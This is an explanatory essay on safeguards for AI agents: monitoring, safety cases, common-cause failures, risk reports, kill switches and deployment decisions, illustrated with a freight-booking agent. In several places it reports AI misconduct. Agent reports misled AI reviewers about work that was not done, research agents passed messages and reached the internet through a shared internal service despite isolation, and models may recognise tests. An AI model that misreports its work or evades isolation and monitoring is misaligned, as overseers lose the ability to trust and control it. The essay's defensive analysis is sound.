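The finished work can be just as misleading. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AIs whose reports convinced AI reviewers that the work had achieved things it hadn't, sometimes even when the reviewers had instructions to look for exactly that kind of cheating. These are one user's observations, so they don't show how common the problem is. The supplier's monitor should compare the agent's claims with records the agent can't write, such as the warehouse's delivery log.

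Written reasoning may also become less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is working on monitors that read activations instead. A company that rents its model will have to rely on the vendor for these monitors.

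An alarm reduces harm only if someone acts on it, and Knight Capital's staff generally didn't read the emails that mentioned the fault. If the supplier's monitor raises an alarm within a minute but the purchasing manager takes three hours to see it, the agent can place another 60 orders. The monitor should be able to suspend new orders by itself, and staff should be ready to place urgent ones by hand.

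### Limiting what a model can do

Developers can also reduce the danger by withholding a model or removing some of its abilities. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview could cause too much damage for a general release. It expected that models with similar abilities could be released more widely once defenders had strengthened important systems and safeguards had improved. Withholding a model gives defenders time, but only until another developer releases a similar one.

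Another method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. A capable model can probably work out a lot about hacking from what it has learned about ordinary programming.

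Anthropic has studied a more flexible method that confines potentially dangerous knowledge to separate parts of a model, which the developer can switch on or off. A vetted security company could then use a model with hacking knowledge, while a freight company's agent ran without it.

Such removals help prevent misuse and keep agents from breaking into other systems. They do much less to prevent ordinary failures in the five jobs, because a purchasing agent needs the same knowledge to order the right amount of insulin as to order far too much. Using a less capable model isn't clearly safer either. Anthropic finds that such models are worse at finding ways around restrictions but misread situations more often.

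Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern AI, wants to build AI without goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would only predict and explain. One part would generate theories to explain what people have observed. Another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect its uncertainty.

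A Scientist AI could advise an executive or suggest experiments, but it couldn't run a warehouse. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for an agent. Before the purchasing agent placed an order, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the order would cause harm, and a separate program would block the order if that probability was above, say, 1 in 10,000.

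The paper sets out a research plan, not test results from a finished system, and hard problems remain. Someone would still have to define harm, a difficulty Melo and colleagues also found with their judge program. The guardrail would have to predict the consequences of an order at least as well as the agent did. A company could also turn a pure predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would earn the most money and having a program carry out the answer.

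### How far to rely on alignment

Some researchers think that only alignment will work in the long run. *Returning to ARC*, an essay about work at the Alignment Research Center, argues that even people who are optimistic about monitoring and control usually expect both to break down eventually, when people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even if it is pointed out to them. The essay adds that different methods may well fail at about the same time. If so, a company can't make up for losing one method by adding more of the others.

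Others accept that alignment is necessary but think it is too immature to rely on. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. Redwood Research is more pessimistic, even about current models. Kutasov and colleagues report good results but say their tests can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

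Anthropic's engineers recommend building enforced limits first, then using training and classifiers to steer the model within them. This order is best for the purchasing agent because the supplier can build and test a spending cap this week, and the cap will work whatever the model's motives. The argument for alignment is stronger where nobody can write a suitable limit. For example, no rule can determine whether a merger is wise, so a company that takes an AI's advice on one already depends heavily on the model's honesty and competence.

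The same will be true of more jobs as AI systems do more work that people can't judge. Until developers can show that good behaviour in tests carries over to unfamiliar situations, the supplier should set its agent's caps at a loss the business could survive. It shouldn't raise them just because a new version of the model scores better in tests.

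## Combining the safeguards and deciding whether to deploy

A company that has capped its agent's spending, narrowed its permissions and set up a monitor still has to decide whether these safeguards are enough. Engineers in several other fields make that decision with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the method to advanced AI. They had catastrophes in mind, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and gave 0.1 percent as an example of the highest acceptable probability over a set period. A freight company can follow the same six steps for smaller losses:

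1. Define the system and the decision. The system includes the software around the model and the people who review its work.
2. Specify the unacceptable outcomes, such as "one fault costs us more than €50,000".
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, such as "only two administrators can change the spending cap".
4. Divide the system into smaller parts. One part might be the booking agent together with the program that checks its orders.
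5. Show that each part is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. Show that the parts are unlikely to cause one in combination.

The claims have to be specific enough to test. For example, an engineer can test "the booking system rejects the 21st truck of the day" by trying to book 21 trucks, but "the agent is safe" is too vague to test.

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments for safety into four types:

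| Type | What the developer claims | Example for a booking agent | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system can't cause the harm in any realistic setting | The model can't break into a carrier's computers | A newer model can |
| Control | The system can't cause the harm with these safeguards in place | The booking system blocks the 21st truck | The agent finds a way around the block |
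| Trustworthiness | The system could cause the harm but won't | The agent never misled a carrier in tests | Real work differs from the tests |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the system safe | A second AI approves the agent | The adviser makes the same mistake |

For an inability argument, testers list the ways a model could cause harm, design tasks it would have to be able to do first, and train it on those tasks to see whether it still fails. For a control argument, they assume that the model and some of its users will choose their best strategy for causing harm, and then try to defeat the safeguards themselves. As models become more powerful, Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability, then on control and trustworthiness, and eventually on deference.

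Clymer and colleagues rate isolation, a control argument, as practical and potentially strong, but poorly suited to very powerful systems. Isolation also suits the booking agent poorly, however weak or powerful the agent is, because it has to contact carriers. Of the 16 arguments they assess, monitoring is among the three with the best overall ratings, though none gets full marks.

Approval should last for a fixed period, and auditors should be able to revoke it if new evidence contradicts the safety case. Clymer and colleagues also want reviewers to read a "risk case", in which someone argues that the system is dangerous. The freight company could ask an engineer who didn't build the agent to write it.

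### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose the company has three safeguards, and each misses 10 percent of the agent's failures. If their misses are independent, 0.1 percent of failures get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that one cause defeats all three in 5 percent of cases, and that they fail independently in the rest. Together they then miss 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1 percent of cases, which is about 50 times as many as if they always failed independently. This is a common-cause failure, like the one in Anthropic's shop. If the 10 percent figures already include the 5 percent of cases with a common cause, the total is 5.0 percent.

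| Safeguards | Failures missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Three, fully independent | 1 |
| Three, with a common cause in 5% of cases | 51 |
| The same, plus a fourth that the common cause also defeats | 50 |
| The same three, each improved to miss only 5% otherwise | 50 |
| The same three, with the common cause halved to 2.5% | 26 |
| The same three, plus a fourth that the common cause doesn't affect | 5 |

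If a single cause can make all the safeguards fail together, improving them or adding more that share this weakness does little to reduce the risk. The company reduces it much more by removing the cause or adding one safeguard of a different kind.

Nobody will know the 5 percent figure precisely, but even at 1 percent, the safeguards would miss about 11 failures per 1,000 instead of 1. A company therefore shouldn't multiply its miss rates together unless it has good reason to think the safeguards fail independently. Testing each safeguard separately won't show this, because each could pass its own test while depending on the same password.

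Some common causes are easy to look for:

- **Shared credentials.** If the agent's account can also edit the spending cap and the monitor, an attacker who takes over the account gets past both.
- **The same model on both sides.** An agent and the AI that reviews it may misread the same email, and so may a carrier's sales agent.
- **One tired team.** The clerk who approves bookings may also answer the monitor's alarms and phone the carriers. At the end of a 12-hour shift, all three checks get worse together.
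- **Shared data.** A cap based on expected demand, a monitor and a human reviewer can all rely on the same wrong delivery list.

Shared software can do the same. During OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, agents were supposed to be cut off from each other and from the internet. But they left messages for one another as files in Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages, and used the same service to reach the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

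To search for common causes of failure, an engineer can list the account, model, data, staff and outside provider that each safeguard depends on. Anything listed for more than one safeguard needs a closer look.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's reviews

Anthropic has published arguments of this kind about its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a practice version, put the risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic had raised its estimate for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents.

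Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that estimate with eight claims. "Pervasive" misalignment affects a model's behaviour generally, while "context-dependent" misalignment appears only in some situations. The last column compares the claims with Clymer and colleagues' types.

| | Anthropic's claim, shortened | Closest type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Inability |
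| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Trustworthiness |
| 3 | Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Trustworthiness |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Trustworthiness |
| 5 | Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Control |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Control |
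| 7 | The list of threats is sufficient | None, since it concerns the analysis itself |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Trustworthiness |

Anthropic is less confident in its safeguards against hidden, pervasive misalignment ("somewhat likely") than against the other kinds ("likely"). The argument therefore depends heavily on claim 3, that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. Anthropic gives four reasons for this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the details of how it trained these models, and its alignment tests. It considers none of them conclusive, and judges that each one alone shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

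Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20 percent probability of hidden misalignment (odds of 1 to 4), and each reason halves the odds. Four independent reasons lower the odds to 1 to 64, or about 1.5 percent. If all four rest on the same assumption, they count as one reason, and the odds fall only to 1 to 8, or about 11 percent.

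Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that did so could look less capable under claim 1 and better behaved under claim 3, so the arguments for both claims could fail from a common cause.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence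 suggested.

The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but METR says Anthropic made no redactions and the conclusions didn't change.

In Clymer and colleagues' terms, METR accepted the inability argument, which gets weaker as models become more capable, and had serious doubts about the others. In its earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 edition, METR judged that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion on AI-run research. METR had far more access to private data for its review of the August edition, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early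 warning threshold.

A safeguard can also be off without anyone noticing. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that it hadn't noticed earlier, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists another disclosure, of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. If a classifier misses 10 percent of failures while running and is off for one month a year without anyone knowing, it misses 1/12 + 11/12 × 0.1, or 17.5 percent, over the year. The evidence for each safeguard should therefore include a regular check that it is running, such as planting a failure every day to see whether the safeguard catches it.

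*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises the more basic objection that AI companies' safety claims are still too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks outside investigators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence. The objection is strong against words like "somewhat likely" in a claim about catastrophe, but it applies much less to the freight company, whose most important claims are about a truck limit and a price limit.

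OpenAI is also cautious about safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, it calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. By November, OpenAI required a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before a model could move from research to staff use, or from staff use to release.

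### Stopping a model and cleaning up afterwards

Most safety cases for an agent will include a claim that people can stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system works on the computers that run the model, so it doesn't depend on each researcher having written a stop function. Output also halts if the central system fails. The delay comes from cached permissions, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero, according to 日本時事新聞.

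The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. On 20 September, a research agent got onto the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor caught this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. An agent that booked one truck a minute could book about 150 trucks in two and a half hours, but at most one in 35 seconds. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if its monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

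Control Room covers OpenAI's research, so a freight company needs its own way to stop the agent it rents. Stopping the model does not undo its earlier actions. The carriers still have their bookings, and a stolen password still works until someone changes it. If the agent scheduled a program on another computer, that program will still run.

A halt plan therefore has to cover the hours after the halt. The company should block the agent's accounts, look for anything the agent scheduled, list its recent bookings and phone the carriers about the bad ones. Someone also has to find trucks for the loads the agent hadn't handled yet.

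### Four possible decisions

A reviewer can start with the worst outcome and ask whether anything outside the model keeps it to a loss the company could accept, even if the model behaves as badly as it can. The answer leads to one of four decisions:

| Decision | When to choose it |
|---|---|
| Deploy | Tested limits keep every unacceptable outcome unlikely or affordable, and staff can stop the agent and clean up |
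| Narrow the role | One part of the job creates a risk that the company can't limit, and the agent is still useful without that part |
| Keep in testing | The safeguards look adequate on paper, but a test could still show that they don't work |
| Do not deploy | The company can't limit the risk, can't remove it without removing the benefit, and has no test that would settle the matter |

The person who wants the agent shouldn't decide alone whether to deploy it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, company leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions. A smaller company could ask its head of finance to decide after reading both the safety case and the risk case.

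### A freight agent from start to finish

Suppose the freight company hires about 15 trucks a day from outside carriers. Its dispatch manager proposes an agent that would book all of them, every day of the week, from any carrier that emails an offer. The loads would include refrigerated medicines. The agent would run on a rented model, and the booking system would limit it to 20 trucks a day at no more than €1,500 each.

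The engineer who writes the risk case finds four problems:

| Unacceptable outcome | Proposed safeguard | Problem | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fault wastes more than €50,000 on trucks | The daily limit, and a clerk who checks bookings on weekday mornings | A fault that starts on Friday could run for three days and cost €90,000 | The booking system locks until someone has checked the previous day's bookings |
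| A criminal posing as a carrier drives away with a load | The agent, a second AI and a clerk all examine the carrier's documents | All three rely on documents from the same email | The agent can book only carriers that staff have phoned, using a number from a public register |
| Medicines spoil because no refrigerated truck comes | An instruction to book medicines first | The agent might not follow the instruction | Staff book these loads |
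| An ordinary load has no truck | None | An agent that forgets to book sends nothing for a filter to block | A separate program lists loads without a truck at 3 p.m. the day before |

The lock limits a booking fault to one day's trucks, or 20 × €1,500 = €30,000.

The fraud problem shows why it matters whether checks fail independently. Suppose the company gets ten fraudulent offers a year, each for a load worth €100,000. If the three checks each miss 10 percent independently, the company will lose a load about once a century. If a good forgery defeats all three in 5 percent of cases, it will lose one about every two years, at an average cost of €51,000 a year. Phoning each new carrier adds a check that a forged email can't defeat. A criminal could still take over an approved carrier's email account, so the company also requires drivers to give a code sent to the carrier's registered phone.

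The first decision is to narrow the agent's role. Staff will book the medicines and approve new carriers, and the agent will book ordinary loads from the approved list.

The second is to keep the agent in testing. An engineer tries to book a 21st truck and a truck for €1,501, and the booking system rejects both. The engineer then logs in with the agent's account and finds that the account can raise the limit. Anyone who took over the agent could have removed its main safeguard, so the company moves the limit to an account the agent can't use and repeats the tests.

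Next, the agent works alongside staff for a month, but the company doesn't send its bookings. It proposes about 330 bookings and makes no serious errors. At 95 percent confidence, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 0.9 percent, which would mean about 34 errors a year across the 3,750 trucks the company hires. At €1,500 each, those errors would cost €51,000 a year. If the agent saves €90,000 a year in staff time and lower prices, it is still worth using at that error rate.

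The company then deploys the agent for six months. It writes down in advance what would end its approval:

- The agent makes a booking above either limit or with an unapproved carrier. This would mean that a hard limit has failed, so staff stop the agent the same day.
- Staff take more than 30 minutes to respond to a planted alarm in two drills.
- The agent's wasted bookings cost more than €10,000 in a month.
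- The vendor changes the model. The agent goes back to testing until it passes again.

If the company hadn't been able to enforce the truck limit outside the agent, one bad night could have cost far more than €50,000, and the right decision would have been not to deploy the agent.

### The case for refusing, and the costs

The case for refusing to deploy is strongest when a single failure would be too large to survive and nobody can put a hard limit on the loss. Averages can hide this risk. Suppose an agent saves €90,000 a year but has a 0.5 percent chance each year of causing a €10 million loss that would bankrupt the company. The expected loss is €50,000 a year, less than the savings, so the agent looks profitable. Over ten years, though, it has about a 5 percent chance of bankrupting the company.

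Weak evidence is another reason to refuse deployment. Suppose an assessment returns "low risk" 90 percent of the time when the risk is low and 60 percent of the time when it is high. A reviewer who initially considers low and high risk equally likely should be only 60 percent confident that the risk is low after seeing that result. METR raised this kind of doubt about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

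Refusing to deploy an agent has drawbacks too. Clerks also book the wrong trucks, and the freight company should count their errors before it decides that 34 a year is too many. If a hospital waits longer for supplies because a company rejected a good agent, some of the harm falls on patients.

AI developers add that their rivals may go ahead anyway. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the company's strategy a "race to the top" and argues that its safety practices influence others far more if it stays among the leaders. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces this argument and the criticism from Nathan Calvin that prompted it. Calvin complained, among other things, that Anthropic had dropped its commitment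 to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

The freight company shouldn't give the argument about rivals much weight. If a competitor deploys a reckless agent, the company may lose some customers by waiting, but the competitor's decision doesn't make the company's own agent any safer. The argument is more serious for AI developers, because a rival's dangerous model could harm everyone, including those who chose to wait. But every developer can use it to justify going ahead, so it doesn't help any of them decide when to stop.

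Written stopping rules have the same weakness if only one company follows them. OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its highest risk level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) notes that this commitment is voluntary and reports that experts thought OpenAI might already have crossed its own red lines. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic replied that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, and neither company stopped altogether.

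OpenAI has since proposed shared thresholds, at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards work before going further. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. Because the thresholds would apply to every developer, stopping would be less of a disadvantage, but OpenAI has not specified where they should be set or how a developer would pass.

### Keeping the strongest models internal

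A developer can also compromise by using its strongest model internally without releasing it. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it had no plan to release Model 2, an internal model that appears to be more powerful than its Mythos models.

A company's rules for internal use can be looser than its rules for release. One of Calvin's complaints, in a list Mowshowitz reproduces, is that Anthropic has a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules on internal use. Amodei also defended that framework as necessary for flexibility.

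Internal use reduces some risks. Criminals can't ask the model for help unless they steal it or get inside the company, and far fewer people can trick it into doing harm. Internal use also gives defenders time to prepare.

But keeping a model internal leaves it in a very sensitive place if it is misaligned. At OpenAI, models in internal use can reach the internet and the company's workplace chat, source code and internal systems. OpenAI treats moving a model out of the research sandbox as a large change in risk. Anthropic claims in its risk report that catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is more likely to come from internal use than from customers' use. If that is right, keeping a model internal does little to reduce the larger part of that risk.

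A company that lets only its own staff use a model has narrowed the model's role but has still deployed it. The company should therefore write a safety case for internal use, starting with whether the model can change the software that monitors it or the training of the next model.
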